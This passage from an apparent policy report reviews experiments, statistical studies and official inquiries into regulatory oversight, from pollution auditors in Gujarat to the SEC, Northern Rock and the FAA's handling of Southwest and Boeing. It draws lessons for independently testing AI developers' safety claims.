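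The plants then polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's penalties, because plants that expected only a letter had little reason to clean up. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants less than 50 per cent over.

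The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment, re-checks or accuracy pay each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also doubt that the parts would work alone. Without re-checks, auditors could collect higher fees and still not measure anything. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks.

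The old system was so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved on it, and auditors who already do real work have less room to improve. Two years is also too short to tell whether the re-checkers would eventually have colluded with the auditors. The experiment still persuaded the board, which issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

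### More visits or better-aimed visits

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the board's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they rule out a lack of sanctions and any difference in how the board followed up the visits as explanations for the small rise.

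They argue that the extra inspectors went to the wrong places. When officials chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to those they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the board chooses its targets and estimated that inspecting a plant the board has chosen cuts pollution three times as much as a random inspection. That estimate comes from simulations with the model, so it is less certain than the experimental finding that the extra visits did little.

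This complicates a standard defence against capture, which is to give officials less discretion. By these estimates, replacing the board's judgement with a lottery would lose two-thirds of the benefit of each visit. But the board had poor information about who was polluting, and the researchers calculate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The audit reports should have supplied that information, and the first experiment shows why they did not.

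American evidence also suggests that inspectors could choose their targets better. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, examines workplace-safety inspections that officials assigned partly at random. It estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent, and that sending inspectors where a statistical model predicts the largest benefit would prevent 66 per cent more injuries at the inspected workplaces for the same money.

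### What Norwegian firms admitted

Many trust-based arrangements have no outside auditor and depend on the firm's own report. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, compared such reports with what inspectors find. Before 2007, Norway's environmental agency had barely enforced its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It then began checking a population of about 2,000 importers, and randomly chose which ones it would visit and which would audit themselves.

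The agency used the same form for both groups. Either an official filled it in during a visit, or the firm filled it in and posted it back. The agency then judged from the form whether the firm was breaking any rule. It found violations at 54 per cent of firms in the 114 visits and at 30 per cent in the 420 self-audits.

Because firms were randomly assigned to a self-audit or an inspection, the two groups should have broken the rules equally often. If they did, and if every firm that admitted a violation really had one, then out of 100 self-audits, 30 would report a violation and 70 would look clean, but 24 of those 70 firms would have failed an inspection. About one in three clean reports was therefore wrong. The true share may be higher, since inspectors also miss violations. Telle acknowledges that some of these firms may not have known the rules, rather than being dishonest, but an overseer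 relying on their self-audits is misled either way. The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so firms may have admitted the minor ones and omitted the serious ones, or the reverse.

Audits improved later behaviour. Of the firms that the agency had not audited the year before, 41 per cent had a violation, compared with 26 per cent of the firms it had audited. A visit reduced the next year's violation rate by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit reduced it by 12.

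The agency sent a random group of firms a letter warning that audits would become more frequent, but the letter had no detectable effect on how they did compared with other firms when audited. They may not have read the letter or believed it. Telle's other explanation is more troubling for the enforcement pyramid. The agency usually answers a first violation with a warning and punishes only firms that then fail to fix the problem. A firm that expects only a warning the first time can wait until it is caught, so a higher chance of detection hardly matters to it, and it has little reason to look for its own faults.

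Telle suggests that agencies could cheaply make self-audits more reliable by requiring firms to hire a consultant to approve the audits. The Gujarat results are a strong reason not to let the firm choose the consultant.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Auditors in Gujarat who reported dust levels without measuring them presumably did so knowingly, but an honest assessor can also reach the conclusion a client wants. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, affiliated participants with a party that had an interest in the answer, then compared their public statements with their private judgements. Participants had clear incentives to be objective in private, but their private judgements still favoured the party they were affiliated with. The private judgements were close enough to the public statements that the researchers concluded participants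 believed their own biased assessments.

That fits an earlier argument about American accounting scandals in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). The paper calls the process moral seduction, because professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Self-interest may work automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought.

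If that is right, rewarding accuracy will not be enough when the assessor has to make a judgement. It seemed to work in Gujarat, but there the researchers had also taken away the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor, and a chimney reading requires little interpretation. Tests of AI models involve both measurement and judgement. A second team can repeat a count of how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but a friendly relationship with the developer can more easily influence an opinion about whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

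Disclosing a conflict of interest is a common response to it, but can backfire. In an article that Decision Science News summarises, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure might even increase bias, because advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel morally licensed to give slanted advice. Disclosure also does little to protect the people who receive the advice. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* cites research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears, as a reason why bad advice is hard to disregard afterwards. Stating in a safety assessment that the developer paid for it therefore informs readers but does not make the assessor more objective.

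### Testing a few giant firms

Auditors told the truth less often when the firm they examined chose and paid them. This effect should carry over to technology, since nothing about it is specific to textile plants. It is most directly relevant to company-paid evaluators of AI. Public institutes depend on a developer for permission, not money. It is reasonable to infer that needing permission affects an examiner as a fee does, but none of these experiments tested this by varying an examiner's access.

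Random assignment is harder to transfer. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so an auditor who annoyed one plant was unlikely to draw it again the next year. If three qualified assessors shared six AI developers, each would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same developer again. The developer could not influence the draw, but it could still offer helpful assessors other contracts or jobs. Paying assessors for accuracy would do little to offset such offers. The best and worst rates in Gujarat differed by $350 an audit, while a delayed product launch can cost a large technology company millions. Assessors also need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, but that gives the two sides longer to grow close.

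Re-checks should transfer better. Because there are so few firms, a government could repeat far more than 20 per cent of the important tests, provided the second team gets the same version of the model. If a developer's safety report makes 50 factual claims, five of them false, and officials re-test ten at random, they have a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Random checks are therefore better at exposing a habit of false reporting than at finding a single dangerous fault, so officials should also run targeted checks, with the freedom to look wherever they are suspicious.

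An experiment that randomly assigns whole AI companies to different oversight systems is unlikely to settle these questions, because there are too few of them. With six firms, there are only 20 ways to choose three for a new system, so even if those three all did better than the three under the old one, chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty. Officials could instead randomise within firms, by drawing lots for which claims or model versions to re-test.

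Gujarat's board also had powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. It could have a plant's electricity cut off, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the study. Honest audits reduced pollution because plants feared how the board would act on them. Even though the penalty for not filing was closure, around 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers saw signs that these included the dirtiest plants under the old system. A developer that is allowed to decline testing can avoid scrutiny more easily than those plants could.

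## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes and long-serving inspectors

Experiments on overseers seldom last more than a year or two. Statistical studies of existing programmes can follow thousands of plants for a decade or more, but the firms in them usually chose whether to join. Any difference between members and non-members may therefore have existed before the members joined.

### Responsible Care

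The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. No government body ran it, so its record shows what a voluntary commitment achieves with very little to enforce it.

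Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short.

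King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry using the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file by law. The reports covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The listed substances range from chlorine gas to food colouring, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats a smaller accidental release as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

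Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme in 1990, as were larger and better-known firms. Members then improved about 0.11 standard deviations a year more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also found that, after the programme began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2.

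The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions and still lag behind. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent since 2017 and their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent. The trade association's figures cover members only, so they cannot show whether the programme made any difference.

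King and Lenox think the programme suffered from adverse selection, attracting the firms with most to hide. Membership makes all members look alike, which benefits a heavy polluter more than a clean firm. After an accident, the polluter can cite its membership as evidence that it took care. Membership also reduces outside pressure, so the firm has less reason to clean up. There is some evidence that membership did protect firms. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its programme.

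King and Lenox can say with more confidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down. When they compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that changed status after 1990, since the number of members rose only from 130 to 160. It therefore has little power to detect an effect in either direction. Firms that joined later were much like existing members and there was no sign of clean firms leaving, so adverse selection did not get worse over time.

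Accidents are a partial exception. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. To correct for firms choosing whether to join, they used differences in regulatory pressure over pollution, which should affect membership but not accidents. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, they estimated a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

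The benefit seems to have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant difference in accident rates between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the programme helped only early on, or that the rest of the industry caught up. They also point out that a firm has its own reasons to prevent accidents, which could explain why members did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

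### What outside certification added

The trade association first tried to check its members in 1996, when it introduced peer review. Visitors from other chemical companies looked at a member's procedures but did not audit the company or identify violations of the law. Li and colleagues describe a telephone test by a campaign group, which called 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and of those only 17 per cent answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the required information.

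In 2002 the association decided to require its members to get certified by independent outsiders. The requirement began in 2005, with the first round to be complete by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certification every three years. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report said King's work with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme. King also lists impartial evaluation among the features that successful programmes share, along with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

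Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible average effect on pollution under any of several statistical models. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants. The 2014 paper by Li and colleagues had cited an early draft of this research as evidence that certification reduced pollution, but the published version does not support that claim. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

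One likely reason is that the certifiers examined management practices. The original codes had set no limits on emissions, and a plant can have good procedures on paper and still pollute heavily. Certification may also have had little left to add, since the association had recognised by 2002 that American law had caught up with the programme's requirements. Some plants may have improved even though the average effect was too small to detect.

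Certification has a better record outside Responsible Care. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants improved their environmental performance after adopting ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that outside auditors certify. But each plant chooses whether to seek that certificate, and those that do may already have been planning to improve. In Responsible Care, the association required every member to get certified, including the reluctant ones.

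An outside auditor under the White House accord can confirm that a company's safety committee meets and keeps minutes without learning whether the company's models are safe. To do more than certification did for Responsible Care, auditors will need to test the models or the company's claims about them.

### Promises made under surveillance

Responsible Care operated with little government involvement, but Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants that promised to police themselves while the US government was enforcing the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law. They asked which plants later complied better and which had made only a symbolic promise.

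Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

The result for surveillance matches the prediction from the repeated game. Scrutiny of competitors may help because it keeps a plant that spends money on compliance from losing out to rivals that cheat. The result for threats complicates the economic theory of voluntary agreements, in which firms sign because of a credible threat. Under threat, a firm may sign mainly so that the regulator will leave it alone, and such a firm has little reason to change anything afterwards.

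But officials presumably threaten the plants they have reason to distrust, and those plants might have broken their promises anyway. The result also does not show that enforcement powers are unnecessary, because all the plants were subject to a law with penalties, even when nobody mentioned the penalties. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their findings support frequent inspection with penalties in the background, which is how the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid are supposed to work.

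The result for poor compliers shows a limit of self-policing. As in Responsible Care, the firms that would have benefited the public most by keeping their promises were the least likely to keep them.

### Two examiners for one bank

It is hard to tell a lenient overseer from one that happens to supervise well-run firms. American banking offers a way around this, because two overseers take turns examining the same bank. State-chartered banks answer both to their state's regulator and to a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. To reduce paperwork, a 1994 law let the two alternate examinations at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months.

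Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, treat this rotation as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that assigns cases almost as randomly as a lottery would. A troubled bank cannot choose to have the gentler examiner next, and examiners cannot choose to visit when a bank is weak, so if federal examiners give the same banks worse marks on average, the difference must come from the examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

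Both kinds of examiner apply the same rules and then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. State examiners then reversed some of those downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

Under federal examiners, the banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital against losses and earned lower profits, which suggests that the examiners made them admit to problems and correct them. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due. Because the banks prepared in this way, the ratings probably understate how much stricter the federal examiners were.

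Agarwal and colleagues considered whether the arrangement was an efficient division of labour. A lenient examiner might learn things that a bank would hide from a tough one, or do a quick check between the more thorough federal examinations. They think both explanations unlikely. If state and federal examiners were working together, state examiners would have no reason to undo federal downgrades. State examiners were also most lenient, relative to federal examiners, when the local economy was weak and banks most needed a thorough examination.

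States with larger gaps had more bank failures, and fewer of their banks repaid the federal rescue money they received after the 2008 crisis. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because the rotation does not assign banks to states. Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of state leniency, and a weak economy also causes banks to fail. More convincingly, a larger gap at an individual bank predicted severe trouble at that bank later. The 2013 paper stated that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, while the abstract of the later published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that it "may" do so.

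Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve System, note that American regulators spend billions of dollars a year on bank supervision with little direct evidence that examiners learn anything market participants do not already know. The link between the rating gap and later distress suggests that federal examiners noticed real weaknesses, but it does not show that every downgrade was right.

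State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly because they were concerned for the local economy, and partly because they lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the prospect of later jobs at the banks, which suggests that a ban on such jobs would have done little here. An honest overseer may still go easy on a firm because the government wants it to prosper, and this is a risk wherever ministers are counting on a few AI companies for growth.

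Agarwal and colleagues also found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the two regulators took turns. Before the 1994 law, a bank had faced both in every period. A second overseer adds most when it works alongside the first. If it replaces a stricter overseer half the time, the firm faces more lenient oversight during those periods.

### Auditors who come back

The bank study compares agencies, so it cannot show how an individual examiner changes after years with the same firm. Research on factory auditors comes closer to showing this. Companies that buy from overseas factories often use private auditors to check working conditions, because reports of dangerous or illegal practices would damage the companies' reputations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers.

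In a later summary of the study, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) list the circumstances in which auditors recorded fewer violations:

- the audit team had been to that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- every member of the team was male;
- the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

The finding on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment. It would be less convincing by itself, because suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not.

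In *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), Short, Toffel and Hugill report that audit teams returning to a factory recorded fewer violations than newcomers did. The usual objection to rotating inspectors is that familiarity also brings skill, since a returning auditor knows the layout of the factory, who keeps the real time sheets and what the managers promised last year. If this knowledge were the main effect of familiarity, returning teams should have recorded more violations. The researchers also measured general skill separately from familiarity with a site, and found that experienced and highly trained auditors were the most stringent, recording more violations.

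At least part of the drop on repeat visits may have an innocent explanation, because the factory may have fixed what the team found the first time. Inspections had that effect in Telle's Norwegian experiment. The most informative comparison is between second audits by the same team and second audits by a new one. If the new teams find more, repairs cannot explain the difference.

With that reservation, the results support sending experienced inspectors to places they do not know. A public institute that tests models from several AI developers could rotate staff between developers and keep their general skill. It would lose some knowledge of each developer's systems, which could matter more than it does in factories, where auditors work from a code of conduct and can see many of the problems directly. None of these studies measured how long an examiner needs to learn a complicated system,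 so they do not show how often to rotate staff.

### What these data cannot separate

Firms' ability to choose their regulator complicates even a study whose design seems to rule it out. The rotation fixes which examiner a state bank sees next, but a bank can leave the rotation by switching to a national charter. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were.

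Recorded violations also differ from actual ones. The Responsible Care research uses emissions data that plants reported themselves, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. Factory audits have the opposite problem, since a low count can mean a safe factory or an inattentive auditor. Repeating a random sample of the checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would help distinguish the two, but few regulators or buyers do this.

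The largest gap in this research is how oversight relationships change over time. The Responsible Care studies cover up to 15 years, but they follow plants, not the relationship between a plant and whoever checks it. The factory study distinguishes teams that have visited before from those that have not, so it offers little evidence about what happens by the tenth visit. Those doing the checking could gradually become more deferential in either setting without the results showing it.

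Researchers could test whether familiarity weakens an examiner's checks by comparing the last report of an examiner who had covered a firm for years with the first report of their successor. If successors regularly found long-standing faults that their predecessors had not recorded, that would be good evidence that it does. The test would need many handovers, and the most important supervisory relationships are often one of a kind. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's voluntary supervision covered only a handful of investment banks, which is too few for statistics, although official investigators could still examine documents and witnesses.

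## Official inquiries into failures in banking and aviation

Official investigators can find out what an overseer's staff knew about a firm, when they knew it and what they did next. But governments order inquiries only after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agency supervises 100 firms and has worrying notes about 40 of them, and two of the 40 then collapse. Investigators will find ignored warnings in both cases. Nobody will investigate the other 38, although their files contained much the same warnings. Inquiries are therefore poor evidence of how often such warnings come true, though they show well how officials handled them.

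Four failures have left a detailed public record, two in banking and two in American aviation. In three of them, the overseer had legal powers that it did not use in time.

### Five investment banks that volunteered

Before 2004, nobody in the US government supervised the largest investment banks as whole companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but, as it explained in 2008, no law required the parent companies to hold a minimum of capital or ready cash across the whole group. The SEC therefore invited them to accept supervision voluntarily under its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The SEC directly supervised five of the firms that joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

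The banks had good reasons to join. Members could calculate how much capital their brokerages needed with their own mathematical models instead of the standard rule. The European Union was also about to restrict American securities firms that could not show that a home regulator supervised the whole group.

The SEC's oversight programme left a lot to the banks, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The programme had about 25 people, with a team of three for each bank, and they worked mainly through meetings and informal discussions. Its rules required outside auditors to review each bank's systems for controlling risk, but SEC staff let the banks' internal auditors do this instead, without the authority to make that change.

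Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, dealt heavily in securities backed by home loans. Before the bank joined in November 2005, SEC staff knew that its holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also learned that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that the risk department was persistently understaffed and worked so closely with traders that its independence was in doubt. The bank had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 3 per cent fall in their value would have wiped out nearly all of it.

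The staff discussed many of these risks with the bank, but the inspector general found that they did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised on the audit, found no evidence that the staff had pressed the bank, even informally, to raise capital before March 2008. They seem to have believed they could not ask for more capital while the bank's capital ratio stayed above the programme's minimum of 10 per cent.

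Bear Stearns met that minimum until the end. In early March 2008 it also had about $21 billion in ready cash, against the programme's requirement of $5 billion. But the SEC had based its test on the assumption that lenders would always lend against good collateral. By November 2006 the bank's own planners were using a more cautious 60-day test that relied only on existing credit lines, and were trying to get lenders to commit funds in advance. In the second week of March 2008, lenders refused even secured loans, and within days the bank had to sell itself to JP Morgan.

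The inspector general did not try to determine why Bear Stearns collapsed, and drew no direct connection between the weak supervision and the collapse. But the commission had admitted four of the five banks to the programme before its inspectors finished examining them, which was imprudent whatever happened later. The inspector general recommended finishing inspections first in future, but the division that ran the programme disagreed.

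By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the agency's voluntary supervision programme for investment banks, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the programme failed because banks were free to leave, which weakened its mandate, and because no law gave the SEC authority over them.

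The SEC's lack of legal authority explains only part of what went wrong. The SEC had some bargaining power, because a bank that left would have lost its capital exemption and risked trouble in Europe. Its officials also didn't need a statute to tell a bank that it had too many mortgages. Cox had reason to blame the law rather than the commission's staff. Northern Rock is a useful comparison because its supervisor had the legal authority that the SEC lacked.

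### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that grew quickly by borrowing in the money markets rather than from savers. In August 2007 lending in those markets largely stopped. In September customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government nationalised the bank five months later.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Northern Rock and regulated the whole of British finance under a statute passed in 2000. It held that a bank's directors and managers were primarily responsible for keeping the bank sound. It set broad principles and gave more attention to the firms it considered riskier. The FSA's internal auditors reviewed how this approach had worked at Northern Rock and compared the bank's supervisors with the teams supervising five other firms.

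In February 2006 a panel at the FSA decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. The team in charge had proposed a full review every two years, but managers extended the interval to three (Pollock, *FSA's many failings*, 2008). The panel received no serious financial analysis of the bank because the FSA's procedures did not require any. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), the auditors thought such analysis might have highlighted the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and dependence on markets.

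Supervisors were supposed to keep in "close and continuous" contact with the bank between reviews. Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, reports that they held no meetings for this purpose in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day and the other two were by telephone. Over the same part of 2007, the FSA averaged 43 meetings with each of the five largest retail banks. The auditors found a typed record of only part of one meeting, so they could not tell what the supervisors had discussed.

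Northern Rock's supervisors also had the wrong experience. A department that mainly oversaw insurance companies supervised the bank until June 2006, when a team whose only other firm was an insurer took over. Three heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock in two and a half years, and none met its senior managers. The department responsible for big banks had lost 20 staff in four years, and large takeovers were taking up the remaining staff's time.

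Northern Rock became riskier in 2006 and 2007, but its supervisors entered none of the new risks in the database that might have alerted senior colleagues. Property Week, citing *The Times*, reported that the bank broke capital rules six months before it collapsed and still remained under light supervision. The FSA could have reconsidered that light supervision then, but nothing in its procedures prompted anyone to do so. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would not let a bank run out of cash in a crisis.

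Varma, in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, objects that one can always criticise supervisors with the benefit of hindsight. *FSA under fire over Northern Rock* reports that the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, told members of parliament that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict. That is a fair defence against the charge of failing to foresee a freeze in world money markets, but it does not excuse missing meeting notes or department heads who never visited, because those fell short of standards the FSA was already applying to other banks.

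It is harder to say whether better supervision would have saved the bank. The FSA's board thought this far from certain, according to *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, Mondo Visione's copy of the regulator's press release. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, in its *Fifth Report*, put most of the blame on the directors and their "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty.

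The auditors had found that Northern Rock was an extreme case, so the FSA's board blamed how staff had applied the approach and reaffirmed the approach itself. Seven months later the government had to put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the FSA had supervised largely as it intended. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) attributes the shortcomings in that supervision to flaws in the approach. The FSA's senior managers had deliberately given low priority to banks' access to cash, committed too few people to supervising large banks and been too reluctant to challenge bankers' judgement. An inquiry that examines only the worst case can therefore make a general weakness in supervision look specific to that case.

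### Southwest Airlines and the disclosure scheme

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. An airline that discovers it has missed such an inspection must ground the aircraft at once, and an FAA inspector who learns of the missed inspection must make sure the airline does so.

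On 15 March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA's lead inspector overseeing its maintenance that it had missed inspections. Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, told Congress that the final count was 46 aircraft, which had made more than 60,000 flights over up to nine months (Scovel, 2008, *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*). The lead inspector did not ground the aircraft, but encouraged the airline to report itself through the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a fine.

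Southwest did so four days later and said it was now complying. It kept flying the uninspected aircraft for several more days with the inspector's verbal permission. Between its first call and the last of these flights, it carried about 145,000 passengers on them. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

The disclosure programme had sensible rules, but the inspector did not apply them. An airline had to stop the violation immediately and propose a full solution to its cause, with a schedule and a follow-up audit. Southwest proposed to counsel its staff on the importance of careful reviews and to add one employee. The inspector accepted this and closed the case a few weeks later. He could do so alone because the programme did not require a manager to look at the report. The FAA did not get a list of the aircraft involved until November.

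Southwest violated four such safety directives eight times between December 2006 and March 2008, and the FAA accepted five of those violations into the programme. An airline that can repeatedly disclose the same kind of fault without fixing its cause loses nothing by breaking the rules again, so the game-theory condition for honest cooperation is not met.

One of the FAA's own inspectors had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance in 2003 and began pressing for a wider review in 2006. No FAA inspector had reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and 21 key inspections were at least five years overdue. After the disclosure, an internal FAA review concluded by April 2007 that the lead inspector had condoned the flights. The agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November, and later proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

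FAA managers moved the lead inspector to another office, but the whistleblower fared worse. After an anonymous complaint against the whistleblower, which the lead inspector said came from a Southwest representative, managers took him off oversight work for five months while they investigated. The complaint was never substantiated.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) called the FAA's relationship with Southwest "overly collaborative". The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the lead inspector and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency. In 2003 the FAA had started a customer service initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies asking it for certificates and other services. The investigators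 concluded that managers had encouraged staff to see airlines, rather than passengers, as the customers of safety oversight.

One inspector may have been unusually lenient, but by June 2009 Scovel had found overdue inspections at seven other major airlines, as the Associated Press' *Investigator* (2009) reports. The FAA checked airlines' records after the scandal and found 99 per cent compliance with safety directives, according to Defense Daily's *Public airing of Southwest maintenance lapses*, but airlines' compliance is weak evidence of whether the FAA was checking them. An inspector general's audit that began in 2018 found that people acting for the FAA had approved 88 second-hand aircraft for Southwest without sufficient inspection, according to AVweb's *DOT*. Southwest denied tolerating any relaxation of standards.

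Scovel wanted to keep voluntary disclosure, which can reveal problems that inspectors would otherwise miss. In the audit, he recommended approval of each disclosure by a second official, a check that the airline had fixed the cause, and a delay before former inspectors could represent an airline to the FAA. The FAA agreed to most of this but refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors between airlines. Later research on auditors who return to the same factory suggests that the FAA should have reconsidered.

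### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long appointed engineers who work for manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA itself chose these engineers at Boeing and dealt with them directly. It then authorised Boeing to run a unit that selected and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 Boeing employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

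The FAA also delegated more work to Boeing while certifying the 737 MAX, a new version of the company's best-selling airliner. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of the project's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress passed a law pressing the FAA to use delegation more fully.

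The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that moved the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing first intended it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

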